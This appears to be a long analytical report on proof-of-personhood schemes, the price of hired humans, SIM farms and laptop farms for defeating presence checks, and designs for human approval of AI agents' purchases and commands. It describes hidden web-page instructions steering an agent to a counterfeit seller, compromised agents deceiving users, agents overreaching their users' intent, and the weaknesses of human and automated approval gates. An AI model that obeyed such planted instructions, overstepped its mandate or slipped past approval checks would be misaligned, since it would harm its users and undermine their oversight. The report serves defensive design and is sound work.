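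Proof of Talk points out that a document also proves only that an identity exists, not that its owner is present. Each type of network therefore leaves open a different way to gain extra identities and excludes different people.

| Type of network | Who keeps the count | How one party gains many identities | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan (World) | Selected operators | Buys credentials from real people | People far from an Orb or in countries that stopped scanning |
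| Simultaneous tests (Idena) | The network's shared record | Pays others to take the tests | People who cannot attend at the set time |
| Vouching | Members | Colludes with members or buys vouches | People with few contacts |
| Passport or state wallet | Governments | Borrows or buys access, or holds several documents | People without documents |

The European wallet, due by the end of 2026, will be the largest new test of the government approach. Businesses with a legal duty to identify their customers will have to accept it. Political support is not guaranteed. The United Kingdom abandoned its own digital identity scheme in July after nearly three million people signed a petition against it.

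States still disagree about whether the wallet should include the holder's portrait. A portrait would let a bank compare the person on camera with a picture that the state vouches for, whereas without it the bank learns only that someone unlocked the right phone. The original rules would have made the portrait mandatory, but on 18 June 2026 an EU committee agreed that states could make it optional. The decision protects privacy but somewhat weakens proof of presence, and a bank that serves several countries may have to handle wallets with and without portraits.

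In March, the digital rights group epicenter.works objected that the rules would let existing passkey products substitute for integration with the wallet. Passkeys are WebAuthn login keys, so a site that relied on them could no longer count people. The group also objected that the wallet would only have to hinder tracking across services, whereas an earlier text had ruled out such tracking.

A related European project shows how deployment can undo a sound design. Proof of Talk summarises an August account by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in which a security researcher used a browser extension to make an EU age-verification app accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly. The rollout also left the zero-knowledge features switched off outside a closed demonstration version. Porcelli's limit on visitors depends on each site rejecting tokens it has already seen, so a wallet-based count would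 fail in the same way if sites skipped that step.

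## The price of rented people and devices

An attacker who pays a real person to pass a presence check needs no fake face, copied key or flaw in a chip. The check has nothing false to detect, so its protection is limited to what the attacker must pay for help. World IDs sold for as little as $30 in 2023, and researchers, police and courts have recorded prices for several other kinds of help.

### Solved puzzles

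A solved CAPTCHA is the cheapest help on sale. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought solutions from eight services that passed the puzzles to paid workers. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand. Seven of the services got 86% to 89% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Some workers earned as little as 50 cents per thousand, down from up to $10 in 2007, because employers kept moving the work to cheaper labour markets.

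Motoyama and colleagues argued that a site should judge a CAPTCHA by how much it cuts an attacker's profit. In their spam example, each message earns about $0.00001, a figure from an earlier estimate. At $1 per thousand puzzles, a new email account costs a tenth of a cent and pays for itself after 100 messages. If the email provider closes the account after 50 messages, the spammer loses money despite passing the CAPTCHA.

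In 2010, paying people to solve puzzles was cheaper than writing software to do it. If a program to solve a new type of puzzle cost $10,000 to write, the same money would buy 20 million solutions from workers, and the site would probably change its puzzle before the program had solved that many. Ousat and colleagues cite later research in which AI-based solvers rivalled human workers. The seven services they tested in 2026 listed prices from $0.10 to $5 per thousand solutions, and the lowest price had fallen by 90% since 2010.

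### Adverts that software can post

A presence check may require a person's face, phone or legal identity, while a puzzle requires only their attention. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for tasks that software cannot do. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 adverts publicly visible on 20 February. Posters submitted 99 of them through programmatic channels, which let software use the site without opening its web pages. This does not prove that AI agents acted on their own, because a person could have written a script to post the adverts or approved each one an agent drafted.

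Some of the adverts show signs of automation. One account posted 20 of them a median of 28 seconds apart. Seven other adverts asked workers to phone a public library about its opening hours and send the answer to an address where a program could collect it. The figure of 99 may be too low, since a program that operates a web browser looks like a person using the site. Workers could not tell whether a program had posted an advert, because RentAHuman labelled the poster of each of the 99 as human.

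The median price over all the adverts was $25 per worker, leaving out two joke offers of about a million dollars. Most of these adverts were harmless, although the paper's abstract links the figure to abusive tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar classed eight adverts as account fraud, where the poster wanted workers to open accounts for someone else. The median price for these was $13, and one of them offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. Four other adverts were for someone to stand in for another person at work, at a median of $60 an hour. Five offered about $4 for registering with a cryptocurrency exchange or similar service through the poster's referral link and completing its identity check.

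These are prices that posters offered, and few of the offers led to a hire. The adverts had places for 12,049 workers. The paper reports 295 filled places (2.4%) in one passage and a fill rate of 0.8% in another. The actual cost could also be lower than the advertised price. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did the task and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. A poster who does this regularly gets the work for free, although one trial is not enough to tell how common that is.

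An advert offering $15 to each of 15 people who would open an email account and a phone account drew 87 applications, almost six per place, but a similar advert drew eight. A buyer could probably get 15 accounts for less than $15 each, but cannot count on finding 1,000 different people at that price.

### What the posters want from workers

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 981 listings at the end of May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 779 advertised real tasks. Two coders recorded what each poster required, and a third settled their disagreements. Posters asked for proof of the worker's identity in 30.9% of the tasks. They required the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account in 24.4%, and wanted work, evidence or availability on several separate occasions in 19.4%.

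Someone renting identities would need much the same things: a named person, that person's accounts, and their return for later checks. The audit does not show how many posters intended to rent identities, since a poster may want a worker's name only to know who did the job. Posters had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks by the time of the audit, and YeckehZaare had no data on whether anyone completed or was paid for the others.

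On RentAHuman and the other site, 72 tasks were labeled as posted by an agent or bot. Three-quarters of these required work in the physical world, compared with 44.7% of tasks labeled as posted by a human. That would fit the idea that software hires people mainly to act in the physical world. But the 72 tasks came from only 20 displayed names, 30 of them were research fieldwork, and nobody had checked the labels, so YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

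Both studies effectively describe a single site. Two rival sites had almost no tasks in May. In August, one still had none and the other had four.

### Phone numbers by the thousand

Many websites text a code to each new user, partly to limit how many accounts one person can open. This check loosely resembles hardware attestation, because a SIM card is a chip whose secret key identifies one subscriber to the phone network. SIM farm operators get around the limit by keeping thousands of cards in one place and selling the codes they receive.

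Researchers at the University of Cambridge track the price of these codes in an index. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper behind it, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) lists the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 as $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and laws that require photo identification.

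Strict rules in one country help a website only if a phone number's country matters on that site. A Facebook account can post about American politics without most readers noticing that it was registered with a Russian number, so the buyer can get codes from whichever country is cheapest. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so anyone who wants to pass as a local there needs a local number. Verifications for those two apps cost $1.02 and $0.89 on average, compared with $0.10 for Instagram and X.

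Prices for the same two apps rose in the 30 days before national elections, by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram across 61 elections. The researchers suspect that influence campaigns were buying accounts. But 15% of WhatsApp's average price is 15 cents, too little to deter a campaign with any budget.

A cheap verification code may not work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms can often recognise and block virtual numbers, which businesses rent in bulk, but a number from an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's. If the buyer also pays for failures, a 21% success rate means each working account costs almost five times the listed price.

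Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) describes an October 2025 operation against a SIM farm network, in which authorities arrested seven people and seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 cards. The network rented out numbers from more than 80 countries and had set up close to 50 million fake accounts, or about 1,250 for every card seized. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says one card can serve hundreds of platforms. The network had therefore probably replaced its cards several times or used some numbers more than once on the same platform.

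Each of those accounts earned very little. Eurojust puts the losses of more than 3,000 victims at several million euros, and even €5 million would be only 10 cents per account. The true figure is higher, because other criminals who rented the service also took unknown amounts elsewhere. Still, if each account had required a different person at $13, the network would have had to spend $650 million.

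A month earlier, the U.S. Secret Service (2025) had reported finding more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 cards around New York. The agency linked them to telephone threats against senior officials and warned that such equipment could disable phone towers. 404 Media's *The SIM Farm Hardware Seized by the Secret Service* reported that ticket scalpers commonly use the same equipment. AP's *How a SIM farm like the one found near the UN* (2025) reported that all the cards were already active and that agents had made no arrests, so the farm's purpose was still unclear. The cards could have been used to open 100,000 accounts on each site that allowed one account per phone number.

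SIM servers hold cards without phones, so they cannot pass a check that requires an attested phone. The operator needs a phone farm instead. Neither police report gives a price for suitable phones, but if a used one costs $50, a thousand would cost $50,000, nearly four times as much as a thousand hired people at $13 each. However, the operator can use the same phones on other sites, and WebAuthn is designed to keep sites from recognising each other's users. If the phones are used on four sites, they cost $12.50 per account, slightly less than the hired people.

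### Laptops at somebody else's address

Laptop farms are a more profitable form of device rental. North Korean IT workers have gotten remote jobs at American companies with stolen or purchased identities. The employer mails a laptop to a US address, where a paid host keeps it running while the worker operates it from abroad.

Court cases give some idea of the money involved. The Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities to get work at more than 100 companies and earned over $5 million, or roughly $50,000 per company. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, October 2026) reports charges over a group that earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies, or some $43,000 from each. In September, the department had searched more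 than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. It did not confirm whether the two operations were connected.

Helpers receive a small part of this income. After a court in Georgia sentenced three of them, the Department of Justice (2026) reported that most of the money had gone to the workers overseas. One host, Chapman, billed her North Korean customers $176,850 for her help in a scheme that Fortune (2025) describes as one of the largest of its kind that prosecutors have charged.

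These laptops would have passed a hardware check. Each was a genuine company machine at the expected address, with a live person nearby who could touch a security key on request. A company could instead compare the worker's face with an identity document at hiring and again during video calls, but buyers can try to hire someone for that too. One RentAHuman advert, which nothing links to North Korea, offered $60 an hour for someone to represent another person's profile in job interviews and daily team meetings. The poster estimated 30 hours of work, for a total of $1,800, which is less than 4% of a $50,000 salary.

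### What a thousand people cost

The prices in this table cover different periods and kinds of evidence, so they are only a rough guide to what one pass costs.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A solved puzzle | $0.0001 to $0.005 | List prices of seven services, 2026 (Ousat and colleagues) |
| A text-message code, UK | $0.10 | Yearly average to July 2025 (University of Cambridge) |
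| A text-message code, Japan | $4.93 | Yearly average to July 2025 (University of Cambridge) |
| Accounts opened by a hired person | $13 | Median of eight adverts (Mehta and Deshkumar) |
| A verified account on a financial platform | $150 | One advert (Mehta and Deshkumar) |

Suppose an attacker wants 1,000 accounts on a site that requires a solved puzzle for each one. At typical 2026 prices, having all the puzzles solved costs about $3. If the site instead requires a different live person for each account, the attacker has to hire 1,000 people at $13 each. That costs $13,000, more than 4,000 times as much.

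An attacker who opens *N* accounts, earns *v* from each and pays *c* for each pass makes a profit of

*N*(*v* − *c*).

If a shop gives every new customer a $5 voucher, 1,000 accounts bring in $5,000. Nearly all of that is profit if the attacker only has to solve puzzles, but an attacker who has to hire people at $13 per account loses $8,000. The spammer in the 2010 example would have to send 1.3 million messages from each $13 account to recover its cost, which gives an email provider plenty of time to notice.

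A check that deters a voucher thief may not deter an influence campaign, which doesn't need its accounts to earn money. A government that wants 1,000 convincing accounts before an election might consider $13,000 cheap, and each account would belong to a verified person. Recruiting 1,000 people without anyone talking may be a bigger obstacle for it than paying them.

The price of hiring a person hardly matters when the attacker needs to pass only one check. If a $50,000 payment requires only that some live person approve it, the attacker can hire one for $13, or 0.026% of the proceeds. The attacker may also need an account to receive the money, which at $150 would take another 0.3%. If the bank requires the account holder's own face or key, however, a hired stranger cannot supply either. The attacker then has to deceive one particular person, as the fraudsters did in the Hong Kong video call,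 or bribe them, and the adverts do not list a price for that.

### Raising the price

The $13,000 figure is based on one account per person. If a site lets each person open *k* accounts, an attacker who wants *N* accounts needs only *N*/*k* people. With ten accounts each, 100 people are enough, at a cost of $1,300 for the same wage. Limiting accounts per person therefore matters more than testing whether a live person is present, because without a limit one helper can pass the test all day.

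A service can apply the same principle to what each account may do. Suppose a bank lets a new account receive no more than $500. Moving $50,000 would then take 100 accounts, which at $150 each would cost $15,000, or 30% of the proceeds. The price per person has an effect here because the limit forces a thief to use many accounts. The limit also inconveniences every honest customer who wants to deposit more than $500.

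Repeat checks force the buyer to keep paying. The cheapest adverts on RentAHuman offered $1 for a small task such as following an account. If a helper charged that much to look into her phone again, twelve monthly checks would add $12,000 to the cost of 1,000 accounts and nearly double it. But honest users must pass the checks too. If each check wrongly rejects 0.5% of them and the errors are independent, about 6% would face at least one false rejection in a year.

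To limit that burden, Motoyama and colleagues suggested that a site use its cheap check first and add an expensive one only when an account would start to make a profit for an attacker. They saw Google do something similar in 2010, when it asked for a text-message code after signs of repeated sign-ups. Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand on the black market, then became hard to find at any price. That evidence was anecdotal, and the effect did not last everywhere, since the Cambridge index now shows codes for many platforms selling for about 10 cents.

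Penalties could discourage people from renting themselves out. A worker has a financial reason to refuse a payment *w* if the chance *p* of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss *L*, is greater than *w*. Privacy protections keep *p* low. With a 1% chance of getting caught, the loss would have to exceed $1,300 to outweigh a $13 payment. Losing a personhood credential might cost someone that much if banks, employers and social networks all required one, but very little if only a few forums did.

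Courts have given much heavier penalties to people who helped the North Korean workers. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* reports 18-month sentences for two men who hosted laptops at home. According to the Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, a man who sold stolen American identities to the workers received 60 months and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. The Texas searches came after such cases, so the threat of prison has not ended the trade, though it may have made hosts harder to find.

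It is harder to justify punishing someone hired through an advert. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see only their own task and not what it is for, so someone who opens an account for $13 may not realise that she is helping a fraud. She would pay any fine, while whoever posted the advert may be anonymous or in another country.

Marketplaces could instead screen the adverts. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging adverts that move the conversation to an outside messaging app or offer many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 adverts, and only one of those was harmless. RentAHuman appeared to have no screening, and adverts for mass account creation stayed up for their full term.

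The rules would probably do worse on new adverts. The researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same 303 adverts, and they classed two borderline cases as abusive after the rules had flagged them. The number of abusive adverts is uncertain, because the paper reports that the rules caught 51, but its six categories of abuse contain only 35. Posters could also adapt by rewording their requests, keeping the conversation on the site or splitting a large job into small ones, and AI would make all of that quicker.

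Sellers also switch to other markets when one closes. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped offering codes from Russian numbers by September 2025, but some kept operating from Russia and sold codes from other countries. The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge researchers say their index can track the law's effects once it is in force. Buyers of human help also have alternatives to RentAHuman. Research from 2011 that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of the jobs on one large freelance site involved abuse, such as opening accounts or solving puzzles, before software could post the adverts itself.

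## Human approval of what AI agents do

An AI agent that shops for its owner creates a different problem from a hired stranger who passes a presence check for someone who could not. The owner is honest and may want exactly what the agent orders, but nobody touches a device when the agent places the order. A shop loses the sale if it requires a live person, but if it accepts any agent with a verified owner, it can't tell whether the owner wanted these goods.

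Designers disagree about when an agent's owner should act. She can enrol once and lend the agent her credential, approve only the risky steps, or sign every purchase. To compare these options, suppose Maya asks her agent to buy running shoes for under $100. Hidden instructions on a web page steer the agent to a seller of counterfeit shoes at $95.

### Enrolling once

World offers AgentKit, a toolkit that lets people delegate their World ID to AI agents. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* reports that World launched a test version with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in March 2026.

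Maya visits an Orb, then registers her agent's digital wallet in AgentBook, a program on World's blockchain that links wallets to verified people. From then on the agent works alone. Before each request, it signs a message that names the web address it wants and expires after a short time, so no one can reuse it later. The site verifies the signature and looks up the wallet. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for agents, gives an agent with a valid proof a browser that bot-blocking services recognise, according to its *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*. An agent that pays but has no proof gets an ordinary browser.

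The signature shows only that the agent controls a wallet that a verified person once registered, although Browserbase writes that the proof shows "a real human is behind this agent". AgentKit also works with x402, a payment standard that lets agents pay without a person approving each step. The counterfeit seller could therefore receive Maya's $95 along with a valid proof that a unique human backs her agent, and she might not learn of the purchase until the parcel arrives.

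AgentKit is more useful for counting people. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* describes a sale of 500 hats, limited to one per verified person. Agents placed the orders, and nobody got an extra hat by running more agents. But few people would cheat to get a hat. A ticket tout who expects to make $200 on a concert ticket could easily afford a World ID at the $30 that some sellers accepted in 2023.

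### Approving the risky steps

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes giving the agent its own key. The key stays in secure hardware, and a separate program called the authenticator uses it. The agent can ask for a signature but never holds the key.

Maya starts by signing a mandate *M*, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and the actions that need fresh approval, and sets an expiry date. She signs with an ordinary passkey, using the hash H(*M*) as the challenge, so this works on existing phones without changes.

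When the agent tries to buy the shoes, the authenticator checks the request against *M* and prepares a record

*D* = (site, challenge, H(*M*), counter, action, flags).

The software that launched the agent reads the site's address from the live connection, so a manipulated model cannot supply a false one. If the mandate lists purchases as risky, the authenticator sends a summary to Maya's phone, and her passkey signs H(*D*). That signature is valid only for this purchase. The agent's key signs *D*, and the shop checks both signatures.

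Ganesan replaces WebAuthn's flags for user presence and user verification with *mb*, which records that the agent is acting within its mandate, and *ha*, which records that a human approved this specific action. The signature behind *ha* shows that someone unlocked the user's passkey for this record, but not that the user read the summary.

Suppose Maya's mandate allows any purchase under $100 on a large marketplace and requires her approval only above that. The agent buys the counterfeit shoes without asking her, and the flags are still correct. Ganesan accepts that planted instructions can make an agent misuse any service the mandate permits. Under a stricter mandate, Maya would have seen the order and might have noticed the unfamiliar seller.

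Nobody has yet built the complete system, so nobody has measured how well it works. Ganesan writes that only user studies can show whether people would read the prompts carefully, and excludes from the analysis anyone who knowingly approves harm. On ordinary desktop computers, a software check decides which program may request a signature, and someone with administrator control of the machine can defeat that check.

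### Signing each purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a mode in which the person signs the final order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls this mode Human Present, and AP2's *Flow Examples* goes through it step by step.

Maya's agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a document *C* that lists the goods and the price. The agent prepares one mandate for the purchase and one for the payment, each containing the hash H(*C*). A "trusted surface", a screen Maya can rely on to show the order correctly, displays both mandates, asks for her fingerprint or face, and then signs them. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, and the merchant compares the purchase mandate with the cart. If the agent has changed the price or the size since Maya approved, the hashes differ and the merchant refuses the purchase.

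The hash protects Maya if the cart changes after she approves it, but not if the seller is dishonest. The counterfeiter's document lists the correct price but falsely describes the shoes as genuine, and the screen shows her exactly what the seller signed.

AP2 also has a Human Not Present mode for tasks such as buying shoes once their price falls below $100. The agent repeats what it understood, and Maya approves a set of conditions instead of a finished cart. Her signed conditions include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent later finds a cart that fits, it signs the final mandates with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the cart against the conditions. A merchant that is unsure can ask Maya to approve the final order herself.

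Under AP2, the shopping agent may not present further conditions for approval until it has received a rejection for the earlier ones, which keeps it from using Maya's permission twice. But this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so merchants and payment companies also need to check for repeated use.

The table shows how the proof can be true in each case while the approval is mistaken.

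| Design | When Maya acts | What the shop can check | How the purchase can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentKit | Once, when she enrols and registers the wallet | A verified person registered this wallet | She never saw the order |
| Agent Authenticator | When she signs the mandate, and again for risky actions | The action fits the mandate, and her passkey signed it if the mandate requires that | The mandate is too broad, or she approves without reading |
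| AP2, Human Present | At checkout | An accepted key signed this exact cart | The cart is accurate but the seller is dishonest |
| AP2, Human Not Present | When she sets the conditions | The cart meets the conditions | The conditions leave out something she cares about |

### How payment standards record who was present

A bank investigating a disputed purchase needs to know whether the customer was present. In an earlier version of AP2, the payment mandate showed the card network and the bank directly whether an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. In version 0.2, merchants and payment companies receive the same kind of final mandate whether or not the customer is present, and can tell which by the signature. If the customer is present, the signature comes from her key. If she is absent, it comes from the agent's key, and the conditions she approved accompany the mandate.

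This distinction is less clear under the "Trusted Agent Provider" model, where a key belonging to the company that supplies the agent replaces Maya's key in both modes. The signature then shows that the company vouches for her approval. A bank that wants evidence from Maya's own device has to check whose key signed.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that a merchant may attach a signal that an agent was involved when it sends the transaction to the card network. The protocol also lets the bank challenge the customer directly, as banks already do for some online card payments.

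Other standards bodies are working on the same question. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which reports that Mastercard contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says a second FIDO group is working on separating actions started by users from those started by agents. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let merchants, banks and card networks see what the consumer authorised the agent to do, information they do not routinely exchange today. Until these standards are settled, two banks may draw different conclusions from the same purchase.

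### A touch covers only what the screen showed

Action binding makes Maya's key sign a hash of the action that the software will carry out, so the software cannot carry out a different action under her signature. It does not constrain the text on her screen. If the agent writes that text, Maya can read "Refund $95 to your card" and sign a payment of $95 to someone else.

A trusted display closes this gap by producing the text from the action with a fixed program *R*, so that *s* = *R*(*a*). *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes one such design, Agent Step-Up. A gateway converts the agent's request into a standard description of its effect and builds the approval card from that description. A passkey on the user's phone then signs the description's hash, and the gateway carries out only the action in its stored description. The paper contrasts this with cards that arrive on a separate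 phone but still show the agent's own account of the action, and so leave the gap open.

AP2 requires its trusted surface to run deterministic code with no language model. It also allows one company to play every role, so the company that supplies the agent may supply the trusted surface too. This design protects against a confused or manipulated agent but not against a dishonest company. Even with an honest company, the surface can be trusted only if the phone's software is intact.

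An accurate approval card can still omit information the user needs to judge an action. Suppose an office agent opens a salary spreadsheet, and an hour later asks to email a supplier a file called "summary". The card shows the correct recipient and file name, but nothing on it connects the file to the salaries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, and proposes organising the approval screen around consequences. The paper also cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them, and other work showing that the approved action can differ from the one that runs. Agent Step-Up addresses this last problem, but a user can still misjudge an accurate card.

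The file problem also arises with honest agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond what the user intended.

### How people respond to permission prompts

Coding agents provide the best evidence about human approval because they ask for it so often. Claude Code, from Anthropic, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%.

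A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests they do object when a question seems worth their time. However, people may reject a plan simply because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

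Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for permission. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the test software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, a language model that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

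The human testers and the reviewer also tended to catch the same commands. The testers rejected 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so part of the decline could reflect differences between people who had short and long sessions rather than fatigue. Even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to build up, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so asking less often would not by itself make approval reliable.

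The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than a developer protecting a real project, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the test to support a product change, making the automated reviewer the default for several paid plans on 14 August. The testers judged technical commands, and an ordinary customer may be better at noticing a wrong payee or amount than a developer is at reading a line of code.

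Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. People who approve each step by hand may, for example, be doing riskier work.

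User reports point to a similar weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31 (a few of them also among the 80), the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. The reports leave out the times when a prompt prevented harm, so they don't show how often approval fails.

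Other studies suggest why people stop reading approval requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily more trust in the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, and that showing them a request doesn't ensure they understand it. When login prompts appear many times a day, a face scan or touch is likely to become a habit too.

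### What a human gate stops

Requiring a person's approval works best against software that nobody is watching. Ganesan applied the Agent Authenticator design to five real security incidents. In one, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected copies of their software packages. If each publication had needed a developer's passkey, the program could not have spread by itself. Developers should also find it easier to spot a request to publish when they have published nothing than to spot one bad command among fifty.

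Ganesan credits human approval in only this one of the five cases, and gives part of the credit to keys that do not work on other machines. Keys held in hardware, narrower permissions and controls outside the agent would block or contain the other four, including an attack that collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 computers. These are Ganesan's judgments about an unbuilt design, but they suggest that most of the protection comes from limiting what the agent can do.

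Requiring human approval also slows bulk abuse. If an approval takes ten seconds, one person can give 360 an hour, or 2,880 in an eight-hour day, while a program could send that many requests in minutes. This limit disappears when one signature covers many actions, as it does under a broad mandate. An operator can also raise it by hiring more people to approve requests, so the limit then depends on how much the operator can pay in wages.

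The signed approval also leaves a record that can settle a dispute. AP2 describes its mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user saw, and a bank can use them to show which cart Maya's key approved. But someone who tapped out of habit may find it hard to dispute a charge her own key signed. The record is therefore more valuable to merchants and banks than to customers, unless liability rules account for careless approval.

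The record's value also depends on who writes it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) points out that an agent's own signed log is a self-report, and that a swapped model could still keep a well-formed one. The paper proposes binding each log entry to a hardware measurement of the machine. In a trial on an emulated security chip, the checker accepted a genuine entry and detected a changed model, a replayed measurement and a forged outcome. The measurement covers only the machine's state, so a separate signature must still show that someone authorised the action. Ganesan's design has the authenticator write the log instead of the agent, and gives each service a fingerprint of the log so far, so that a later deletion would be detectable.

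### What a human gate lets through

Asking people to approve only the actions that deserve attention would partly remedy fatigue. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 89% of the dangerous ones. A person who checked only the blocked actions would see roughly 49 prompts, about 9 of them (18%) dangerous. Without the reviewer, she would see 10,010 prompts, 0.1% of them dangerous. Neither of Anthropic's articles tests whether people do better with the shorter list.

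In an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a request to tidy up some work does not authorise overwriting its history. Software, too, has difficulty determining what a person agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

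A person who is paying full attention can still be deceived. A trusted display would not have protected the finance worker in the Hong Kong case, because it would have shown the correct amount and payee. A warning about an unfamiliar recipient might have helped more.

An approval given under coercion also looks the same as a voluntary one, but a bank can reduce the damage by capping the amount, delaying the payment or requiring a second person elsewhere to approve it. Each of these measures delays honest customers too.

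The most common way around the approval gate may be for users to disable or loosen it themselves. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Almost half of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that experienced users used automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some had apparently switched from reviewing each step to supervising the work as a whole, which may be a sensible use of limited attention.

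*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines a middle course, in which users write their own rules about what an agent may do. It cites a review of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between constant approval and an automated reviewer they cannot inspect. The review also found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. Maya's $100 limit didn't fit because she set it with price in mind, and the problem turned out to be the seller.

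Andrew Shikiar, the head of the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents need both limits and human authorisation that others can verify. The limits matter at least as much as the authorisation, because a person who approves 97% of what she sees is a poor last check on a $50,000 payment. If an agent can spend at most $100, one careless approval costs no more than that.

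### Identifying the agent instead

A website can also identify which agent it is dealing with instead of checking whether a human is present. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator registers a public key and signs each web request, and the site checks the signature. Cloudflare uses such signatures to recognise agents. A site can then admit agents from a known company, charge them, or block a company whose agents misbehave, without asking the customer to do anything.

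The signature identifies the operator, but a script can sign with the same key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) therefore proposes a test that a language model should pass and a simple script should fail, roughly a CAPTCHA in reverse. The test is meant to stop scripts from flooding services built for agents, since a script can send junk requests with far less computing power than an agent would need.

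In Xu and Li's test, a site generates a hidden set of facts at random, writes a long report from them, and asks a question about the report. The site can calculate the answer directly from the facts. The visitor sees only the report and has to work out both the facts and what the question is asking. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the challenges correctly and used an average of 1,647 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on each. The test relies on keeping the report templates secret, so Xu and Li advise sites to replace them regularly.

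They also tried to recognise agents by their behaviour. Twelve people, six types of bot and three types of agent made 720 visits to complete three shopping tasks. Four classifiers sorted the visits with an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks they had not seen before. The groups differed in this study, but it included only twelve people and three types of agent, and a new agent might behave quite differently.

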